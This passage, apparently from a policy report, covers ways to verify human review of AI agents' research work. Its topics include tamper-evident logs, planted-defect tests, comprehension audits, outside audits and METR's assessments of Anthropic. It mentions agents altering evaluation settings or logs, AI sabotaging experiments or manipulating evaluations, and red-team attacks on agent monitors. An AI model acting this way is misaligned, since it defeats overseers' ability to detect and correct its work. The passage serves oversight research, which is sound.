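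A reviewer's signature has to specify what that person was responsible for reviewing. BioPharm International published a question from a company whose documents often had up to ten reviewers. The company listed their names and titles but didn't define what each was responsible for reviewing, and an auditor found this inadequate. Without defined responsibilities, each reviewer may be relying on the others.

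Part 11 also calls for system checks that enforce the order of steps where appropriate. A laboratory could use one to keep the agent's memo closed until the reviewer has saved a list of possible faults. Another provision requires that using someone else's signature take at least two people working together. An agent running under a researcher's login could break this rule without anyone intending it, so agents need their own accounts. Human approvals should also require something an agent can't operate, such as a physical security key that the reviewer has to touch.

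Record-keeping rules can also be expensive to follow. After complaints that broad readings of Part 11 raised costs and discouraged innovation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) narrowed its enforcement. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the agency said it would keep enforcing the signature requirements but not, for the time being, Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, validation, copying and retention. Companies still had to keep any records that other regulations required, and the FDA advised them to use a documented risk assessment to decide where they needed audit trails.

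A laboratory could likewise keep full entries for its top-level decisions and a few automatically filled fields for a charting script. Zwetkow (2015), in *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, quotes an FDA test under which an action belongs in an audit trail if it is "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". Opening the discarded documents would pass that test, but scrolling through a settings file probably wouldn't.

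Companies can also follow such a rule superficially. Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented requirements of its kind, because many teams log only who changed what and when.

### Making the record hard to alter

People who have made a mistake may want to change the record of it, and so might a misaligned agent. OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings in July, so a log is not safe from agents that can write to it. Software teams have several ways to protect records, but agents complicate some of them.

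A commit is a saved set of changes to code. Its author can sign it with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the commit since. The signature shows which key was used, but not whether a person used it.

A repository can also block a change from being merged until someone other than its author approves it. But if the agent's account counts as the author, the researcher who instructed the agent can approve the change. The repository should therefore prevent whoever directed the work from approving it. It should also cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards, and log every time an administrator bypasses the approval rule.

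Build provenance is a signed statement that identifies the source code and other inputs used to build a program. The system that builds the program generates the statement. For a trained model, it would identify the code, dataset, reward and settings, which an auditor could compare with the approved versions. Without this comparison, a careful review of version 2 of the filter would not show that the training run used version 2.

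To protect the log itself, a laboratory can chain its entries together with a hash function. This turns any data into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. If *E*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H*ₙ its hash, then:

*H*ₙ = hash(*E*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone rewrites entry 40 to add reasons that the reviewer never gave. The hash of entry 40 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from 40 to 100, so the laboratory should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, where the forger can't change it. Honest corrections can be added as new entries, which also fits Part 11's requirement that changes not obscure earlier information.

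The chain protects false entries as well as true ones, and it can't reveal a review that nobody logged. To find missing entries, an auditor can compare the log with the computing cluster's own list of training runs. The laboratory also needs a way to move old records to new algorithms, because cryptographic methods can weaken over time.

### Five kinds of evidence about attention

A log with thousands of entries is too long to read, so auditors need measures to help them decide which entries to check. Bodkin and colleagues propose five families of measures. The table's column on how each can mislead includes warnings that they do not give.

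| Family | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and whether they defend or revise them as work proceeds | An agent may have drafted the detailed instructions that a person pasted in |
| Interaction depth | How far people probe, clarify and redirect what an agent does | A long exchange may mean only that the agent kept misunderstanding |
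| Inspection | How often and for how long people look at an agent's output | A file can be open while nobody reads it |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate it is, and how much people revised it | An agent can write accurate documents that no person understands |
| Review | How often and how quickly people review code, and how much they comment | Comments may be trivial, and a quick approval may follow a long discussion elsewhere |

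The first four measures rely on transcripts of staff working with agents, which only the laboratory has. Bodkin and colleagues collected only the review measures, from public projects on GitHub. Most of the other measures have not been tried.

Stable measures of attention, such as inspection time, are not evidence of good understanding, and a change in them doesn't prove that understanding is poor. No known value separates adequate from inadequate attention. A sudden fall in inspection time is a reason to examine a team's work, and comprehension audits could eventually show which measures predict trouble.

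Even the time people spend is hard to measure. When Epoch AI estimated the effort behind OpenAI's public Codex repository, it inferred people's working days from the dates of their commits and had no record of the actual days to check them against. A reviewer who spends an afternoon reading and commits nothing would not appear in such data.

### Decisions, working hours and incidents

Chan and colleagues propose company-wide metrics, three of which could draw on involvement records or help to interpret them.

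One way to record human involvement is to survey staff about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. Staff tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised risks that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to its sign-off forms. The answers would help distinguish a person who chose among an agent's proposals from one who accepted its only proposal.

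However, staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey doesn't measure whether the decision was good. Small samples are another weakness. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its model couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17 per cent of staff could plausibly disagree.

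Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that classifies the activity on a person's screen, such as writing code, directing agents or reviewing their output. They would report both the mean and the median share of time for each activity. The difference between the two can show that a few people do most of an activity. If one member of a ten-person team reviews full-time and the others never do, the mean is 10 per cent and the median is zero.

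More hours of review don't necessarily mean closer review, because the agents' output may have grown faster. The software also can't measure mental effort or detect that someone solved a problem on the walk home.

The third metric counts incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation. For each incident, the company would record the system's action, the task, the model, its level of autonomy, the severity of the incident, how the company detected it, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. The count indicates how much oversight the research needs but doesn't measure how much oversight people provide.

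The count can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose agents make 40 such attempts in one quarter and the company detects 25% of them, so it reports 10 incidents. If attempts fall to 20 the next quarter but the company detects 75% of them, it reports 15. An outsider who saw only the totals would think the agents had become worse.

### Work and reasons that people didn't record

Agents that run on a researcher's own computer may never appear in the central log. Bodkin and colleagues list the ways to track them: voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring of each machine, and software that estimates whether AI wrote something. None is very satisfactory. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures on coding agents cover "most, but not all, usage".

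Large training runs are harder to hide than small experiments because they need the laboratory's shared computing power. If the cluster only runs jobs that have a matching entry in the record, even a secret project needs an entry before it can grow. The small experiments that led to the project may still be missing, so the entry should list any earlier unrecorded work.

A reviewer can also ask an agent to write the reasons for a decision. An agent can easily generate "The selection logic is sound and the evaluation is comprehensive", which could describe almost any filter. Reasons are more convincing if they cite something the review produced, such as the 24 long documents in the sample. An agent could cite those documents too, but only if somebody had drawn the sample. Reviewers should state on the form whether AI drafted their reasons. Many, especially those writing in a second language,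 will have an innocent reason for using it, and a ban would probably just encourage them to hide it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Software that watches researchers' screens all day could capture private messages, medical appointments and complaints about managers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem but leave it for companies to solve. A laboratory could record activity only inside the review tool, report working time by team, and limit who can see individual entries. It should also keep the times out of performance evaluations, because reviewers may hurry if they expect a manager to question a long review, or leave files open to make their reviews look longer if they expect praise for it.

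The log would also be valuable to competitors. An entry that explains why a reviewer rejected a data filter, for example, would help them build a better one. Chan and colleagues rate their survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments could collect such data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic offers a partial solution. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and said it aimed to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A laboratory could publish its records of human involvement on similar terms, with the number of entries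 in each risk class, a list of the fields it had removed, and an auditor's statement on whether the missing details mattered. Readers would know what kinds of information were missing, but would still have to trust the auditor's judgment of whether they mattered.

### What a log can prove

Once people know which measures count, they learn to satisfy them. Suppose reviewers understand the work in half of all reviews, and 95 per cent of those reviews produce a thorough-looking entry, with the right files opened, half an hour spent and two questions asked. Suppose 60 per cent of the other reviews produce one too. A thorough-looking entry would then raise the chance that the reviewer understood the work from 50 to 61 per cent.

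Now suppose managers make these measures into targets. Reviewers who don't understand the work learn to leave files open and ask standard questions, so 90 per cent of their entries look thorough. The share of all entries that look thorough rises from 78 to 93 per cent, but the chance that the reviewer behind a thorough-looking entry understood the work falls to 51 per cent, barely higher than for a review picked at random.

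Evidence that a review didn't happen is much harder to dispute than evidence that it did. Suppose the discarded documents exist only on the laboratory's servers, and a complete access log shows that the reviewer never opened any. The reviewer might still have read them on a colleague's screen or discussed them in a meeting, so an auditor should ask about this before accusing anyone. If the auditor rules out those possibilities, the log proves that the reviewer skipped that part of the review.

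A log cannot prove that someone understood the work. They can open every file, wait a plausible time and submit questions that an agent suggested without knowing why the filter removes documents with missing scores. To find out, someone else has to ask them to explain it, or give them a faulty filter and see whether they notice the fault.

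## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and understand the work

A planted defect is an error that someone adds to work to test whether reviewers catch it. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so they get little practice at finding one and can't tell whether they would. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, then learns whether the software had added a threat.

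### False bombs in real luggage

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the false threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

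These rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. In one study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images and found about a third unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of the threats among loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those inside bags. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to find, and some screeners may learn to look for signs of editing instead of bombs. The rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more false threats also do better in a certification test.

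Tests of whole checkpoints have gone far worse. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the staff who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general, Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told Congress that ordinary auditors without special training had carried out these tests, although in 2013 the head of the screening agency had called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The detailed results are secret, but Roth called them "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports.

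Both sets of results can be true, because a false threat image measures whether one person recognises an object on one screen, while the undercover tests also covered the machines, procedures and hand searches. Similarly, a laboratory's reviewers could catch most planted defects in pull requests while researchers run unreviewed scripts from their own folders.

Chan and colleagues propose testing the whole system through oversight red-teaming. A company instructs an AI system to subvert research tasks in an isolated copy of the company's working environment, then measures the percentage of attempts that its oversight detects. The result doesn't show how often agents would misbehave without such instructions, and agents may behave differently in an artificial environment. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal mainly tests automated oversight. To learn what its people contribute, a company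 has to record whether a person or a monitor caught each attempt.

### Planting defects in research work

A laboratory can start with faults from its own past, such as the data filter that turned missing scores into zeros. An organiser from outside the reviewing team puts a similar fault into a copy of a real contribution and submits it through the normal route. The merge system must block this copy even if the reviewer approves it, and the organiser should withdraw it straight after the decision so that no agent builds on it. The reviewer then learns what the fault was. Staff should know that the programme exists, but neither reviewers nor agents should be able to see the list of planted faults.

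The earlier batch of 1,000 changes contains 20 harmful ones. If the organiser adds 40 changes with planted defects, the faulty share rises from 2 to almost 6 per cent. That may make reviewers more watchful, since people miss more faults when faults are rare. The extra reviews take 20 hours, at half an hour each.

Organisers also need to read the reviewers' reasons, because a reviewer might reject defective code only for an unrelated reason, such as disliking the variable names. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, planted 65 defects in software for analysing telescope data, including invented values, sign errors and tests that could never fail. Automated checks stopped 18. An AI reviewer rejected 46 of the other 47 and cited the planted defect as a reason in 44 of those cases. Zhou planted four of the errors twice, once with a software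 test that exposed the error and once with a test that missed it. The automated checks stopped only the first version of each, so only the second version tested the reviewer.

No person reviewed those defects, but medical researchers have tested how well people find errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a randomised trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ assessed papers containing planted errors. On average, they found fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper, and training made little difference. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. A laboratory whose reviewers do badly therefore shouldn't rely on training to fix the problem. It could give them more time, add a second reviewer or assign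 the work to someone who knows the system better.

### What 28 catches out of 40 can show

A team that catches 28 of 40 planted defects has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but its true rate could be quite different. If *h* is the observed rate and *n* the number of planted defects, a standard formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval is:

(*h* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

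If a team catches 28 of 40 planted defects (*h* = 0.7, *n* = 40), the interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, so the team might miss anywhere from under a fifth to nearly half of defects. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 320 planted defects. Small samples also make it hard to rank teams. If a second team catches 22 of 40, that is only weak evidence that it is worse, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

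The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI code reviewer on eight cases, running each case three times. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. The difference looked significant when Kwon treated all 24 attempts as independent (*p* = 0.017), but not after he accounted for the repeated runs of each case (*p* = 0.0625).

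The same thing happens if a laboratory shows eight defects to five reviewers each and counts 40 results. Results on the same defect are correlated because some defects are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard. If that correlation is 0.5, the 40 results give only about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 43 and 88 per cent. Using 40 different defects once each gives much better evidence.

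### Why false alarms count

The share of planted defects a reviewer catches depends on strictness as well as skill, so a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners judge some images as they would at work and told them to clear others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. Ten screeners barely changed their behaviour. Among the rest, the stricter instruction raised detection of familiar threats from 79 to 90 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 9 to 25 per cent.

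At those rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 changes would catch 18 of the 20 harmful ones instead of about 16, but would reject 245 sound changes instead of 88. That many extra rejections could be acceptable for a training recipe but far too many for internal charts.

Reporting both rates is safer than combining them into one score. The usual combined measure is *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *z*() converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Under the stricter instruction, *d*′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the screeners had become worse at telling threats from harmless objects. But another measure, which allows for threats that vary in difficulty, hardly changed.

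In the same experiment, screeners working normally caught 79 per cent of threats they knew from training but only 58 per cent of new ones. A laboratory that keeps reusing the same planted defects will therefore end up measuring how well reviewers remember them.

To measure false alarms, the organiser needs sound contributions as well as faulty ones, and it can be hard to be sure that a contribution is sound. Zhou's AI reviewer rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect (58 per cent), but most of its objections were to real weaknesses, usually in the tests. Someone should therefore read the reasons for each rejection before counting it as a false alarm. Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 defects, and rejected between 0 and 40 changes with no planted defect. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most changes with no planted defect.

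### Learning from real defects

Planted defects are artificial, so a laboratory should also study the real ones that got past review. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The laboratory takes a random sample of its agents' work and records what kind of human review each item received, if any, and how much AI helped the reviewer. Later it compares the levels of review by defect rate and by how long defects took to find, counting severe defects separately.

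A simple comparison can make careful review look harmful, because risky work usually gets more of it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of change | Review | Approved changes | Defects found later | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Full | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Risky | Light | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Routine | Full | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Routine | Light | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| All | Full | 500 | 25 | 5% |
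| All | Light | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

Overall, fully reviewed changes have more defects, but among both risky and routine changes, the defect rate is half as high with full review. Comparing changes within the same class removes most of the distortion. Some will remain if reviewers choose the most worrying changes in each class for full review. The laboratory can deal with this by picking some routine changes at random for full review, but giving randomly chosen training recipes only a light review would be hard to defend.

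The laboratory should follow every item for the same length of time, say 90 days, since defects in older work have had longer to surface. It also needs a fixed definition of a defect, which is fairly easy for code, but researchers may reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that later checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would undercount defects in the agents' work. They expect this metric to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. Its results also arrive late, because the laboratory can count defects only after they have passed review.

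### How a comprehension audit works

A reviewer can spot a fault in a data filter without being able to explain how the filter fits into training. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues published a design for comprehension audits, which are meant to test understanding directly. The people responsible for a contribution explain it to independent auditors, who judge what the team collectively understands rather than the quality of the work.

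The auditors can do a limited number of audits each period. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important, is new or shows signs of hasty review. They study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit. If these show good understanding or a low risk, the auditors can write a screening report and stop. But they must continue with any contribution they chose at random, because dropping the ones that looked good would bias the statistics.

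The team then gets notice of a meeting. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days' notice to give, but it should be too short for people to acquire an understanding they lacked. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors compare the names with the contribution's history and can summon anyone else who had a material role.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after making the contribution. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers in their own words to check them, and follow up on anything vague. They should make allowances for contributors who are anxious, disabled or working in a second language.

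How much the contributors need to know depends on the subject. The questions in the table are invented for the data filter.

| Required understanding | Subjects | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, behaviour of the code, process followed | What happens to a document that the classifier can't score? |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | How did you measure the gain, and how much did it vary between runs? |
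| Limited | Model internals, root causes of model behaviour | None that goes beyond what the field knows |

The team passes if at least one person can adequately answer questions about each important aspect of the work. It gets a conditional pass if it has a gap in a less critical area or lost knowledge when a colleague left. It fails if it has even one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers on something central.

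The contributors can ask for corrections to a draft report. If they still disagree with the findings, they or their managers can appeal to an audit review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

After a failure, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. A named executive is responsible for getting this done. The same pause applies if the meeting doesn't take place in time, so a team can't avoid it by failing to attend. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must roll back the affected releases. After a conditional pass,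 the responsible manager only has to complete the remedies by a deadline.

### Two fictional audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two AI-generated cases that they edited. In one, a team's program trains many versions of a model and sends the highest-scoring one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead replies that the program excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win on tests it never took, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

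The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests had passed. The fault is much like the one in the data filter. The auditor found it only by following up on a confident answer, and would probably have missed it with a fixed questionnaire.

In the other case, an engineer saw one benchmark score swing by six points, reran the tests, got a normal result and reported only that result. The engineer can list three possible causes of the swing, but doesn't know which one was responsible and can't justify leaving out the first run. The engineer passes with recommendations because they understand what they did and can see the weakness in it.

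This fits the purpose of the audit, but it means a pass doesn't guarantee that the work is sound. An evaluation report that leaves out an awkward result could badly mislead other teams, so somebody still has to review the report itself. A stricter auditor might also have failed an engineer who couldn't defend such a choice, so the auditors would need to compare their grading regularly.

### How many audits are enough

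Let *u* be the share of contributions whose teams would fail an audit. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − *u*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out how many audits are needed.

| True failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
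|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A laboratory that runs 17 random audits each quarter would almost certainly notice if teams didn't understand one in four of their contributions. Rarer failures take many more audits to detect. If only one contribution in a hundred would fail, 17 audits would miss the problem about 84 per cent of the time. The missed contribution could be as important as the reward for the next large model, so auditors also need to choose some contributions for their importance.

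Seventeen passes out of 17 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 16 per cent, the value of *u* for which (1 − *u*)¹⁷ = 0.05. A laboratory with a perfect record could therefore still have nearly one contribution in six that nobody properly understands.

Both calculations assume that the auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they recognise only half of such teams, 17 audits have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a 25 per cent failure rate, rather than 99, and a perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of about 32 per cent. The calculations also assume that failures are independent, so 17 contributions from two teams would reveal little about the rest of the laboratory.

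### Neural networks, cramming, blame and competition

Reviewers' understanding can be tested even though nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. People wrote or accepted the training code, chose the data and decided what to do with odd results, and they can learn about all of these. The standard for understanding model internals is limited, and it could slip if the whole industry came to understand less, but it doesn't excuse a team's ignorance of its own scoring program.

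People might cram for the audit meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and someone who learns the work properly in two days at least understands it from then on. But auditors are supposed to judge whether the team understood the work when it approved it, and someone who admits to having learned something since may get a worse grade than someone who keeps quiet. Records made at the time would help. For example, if a reviewer saved a list of possible faults in March, an auditor in May wouldn't have to rely on the reviewer's memory.

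Bodkin and colleagues also hope that the prospect of an audit will encourage people to understand their work, and they cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. This is plausible but far from certain, since professional pilots did not do significantly better when experimenters made them accountable.

Staff could also be blamed for failing to understand a workload that nobody could have understood. The proposal makes understanding a collective duty and forbids the results from affecting discipline or performance reviews. These rules can't prevent all the harm, because colleagues waiting for a paused release will probably find out who couldn't answer, and managers receive the report. The report would be fairer if it also stated how many contributions each person had to supervise, so that readers could see whether anyone could have understood them all.

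Competition is the most serious of these threats, because the pause gives companies a reason to avoid an honest failing grade. A company could reduce the number of audits, turn failures into conditional passes or define contributions so narrowly that each one is easy to explain. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies also want to avoid losing control of their research, and that publishing the results would expose a decline. They concede that rules binding every competitor would be the strongest protection. Until such rules exist, a company should at least write the consequences of failure into its safety framework before the first audit, while nobody knows whose release they will delay.

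### No pilot yet

No laboratory has reported trying comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a three-month pilot in which two auditors conduct 22 audits, which would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if the true failure rate is 10 per cent. A failure in the pilot would not stop any work. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (roughly 7 per audit), not counting onboarding and system access. At two audits a week, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5 per cent failure rate reliably would occupy both auditors for most of a year.

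One goal of the pilot is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90 per cent of the time. But two auditors can agree and both be wrong, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. A laboratory could test the auditors with impostors, much as it can test reviewers with planted defects. It would give volunteers two days to study another team's contribution, then send them to an audit without telling the auditors which groups had done the work. If the volunteers passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would be measuring how well people prepare.

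### Reactor operators and pilots

Other industries have examined people in this way for decades, and Bodkin and colleagues cite the examinations for American nuclear operators and pilots as precedents. Candidates for a reactor operator's licence take a written examination and an operating test, in which they handle plant failures in a simulator and explain equipment and procedures to an examiner. Candidates for a pilot's certificate answer an examiner's questions on the ground, then fly with the examiner on board. Operators and pilots must also show periodically that they are still competent.

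These examinations support the idea that an expert can judge understanding by asking questions, but automated research differs from both jobs. A reactor changes slowly and engineers know the principles behind it, so examiners can use much the same syllabus for years. A laboratory's training system may change every week, so auditors would need new questions for every contribution. Licensing also examines one person before they start the job, while a comprehension audit examines a team after it has done a particular piece of work. The audit is therefore a better measure of whether people understood what they approved, but a worse measure of general competence.

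Operators and pilots must also show what they would do when something fails. The proposed audit is only oral, but auditors could add a practical part. They would give a team a copy of its own contribution with a planted defect and ask what would happen next. For example, they could move the coding model's tests into a folder the model can write to, then ask the researchers to sketch how the reward would change during training. Researchers who understand the scoring program should draw a curve that climbs suspiciously fast.

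## Outside auditors and what the law requires

Even if a laboratory planted defects, examined its teams and published excellent results, outsiders couldn't tell how hard the defects were to find or how lenient the examiners were. Most of the evidence is on the laboratory's own servers, so outsiders can check it only if the laboratory gives them access or a law requires it to.

### What an outsider needs

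To find out whether anyone really reviewed the data filter, an outside auditor has to talk to the reviewer and see the log of what the reviewer opened.

The auditor must also be able to understand the answers. Someone who has never worked on training code could read all 120 critical lines without noticing that the code turns missing scores into zeros. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

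Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is harder to achieve than financial independence, because an evaluator can turn down a company's money but can't study its private systems without its permission.

An outside auditor needs the right to publish unwelcome findings and to disclose what the company removed from them. Otherwise the public will mostly hear about the audits that went well.

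### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column of the table applies the levels to the invented data filter.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could show about the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an outside connection, selected documents, written statements by the company | That a policy on approving training data exists |
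| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents; staff in several departments | That a sampled approval took 8 minutes and the reviewer opened only the agent's examples |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | The review as it happens, and large training runs that nobody logged |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several teams | That somebody forged the log entry |

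At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice. Nominal approval is such a gap, so an audit of human involvement has to start at the second level. There, auditors compare release checklists and escalation logs with what staff tell them about how decisions are made. They can catch negligence and selective reporting, but they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. At the third level, auditors no longer take most of this on trust, and someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The fourth level is meant to withstand even a well-funded attempt to cheat, as arms treaty verification is.

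Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

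The methods listed for the second level don't include planting defects or asking a team to explain its code, though that level's access to staff and records would allow both tests. An auditor could therefore complete the audit knowing that reviews took place, but not whether the reviewers catch defects.

METR's (2026) preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, made before the model's release, resembles the first level. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

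### METR's May review

METR published a more critical review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR examined that argument using some non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it.

Much of the problem was the survey of 16 employees. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question.

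A company can thus be right about its safety without having shown it, and the same could be true of its reviewers. But METR assessed what the model could do, not whether people at Anthropic understood the agents' work or caught the errors in it. METR also didn't judge whether Anthropic had good reason to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

### METR's November assessment

METR had far better access in the autumn. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that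 Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

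The access mattered because a reader of Anthropic's public August risk report alone could easily have missed how close the company was to its early-warning threshold. In that report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

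Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report meant to reduce the risks of fast progress shouldn't speed up competitors. But Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

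METR set out to measure speed, and progress could double whether reviewers were careful or careless. A doubling does make missed errors more serious, because a flawed training recipe that goes unnoticed for a month now affects as much progress as it previously would have in two months. An assessment of human review on the same scale looks feasible. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 1,100 hours, slightly more than the auditor time Bodkin and colleagues estimate for their pilot of 22 comprehension audits.

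METR has come closer to testing oversight in two other exercises. In early 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. But they tested only the monitoring systems, which still need someone to read their alerts and act on them.

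### Evaluators inside the laboratories

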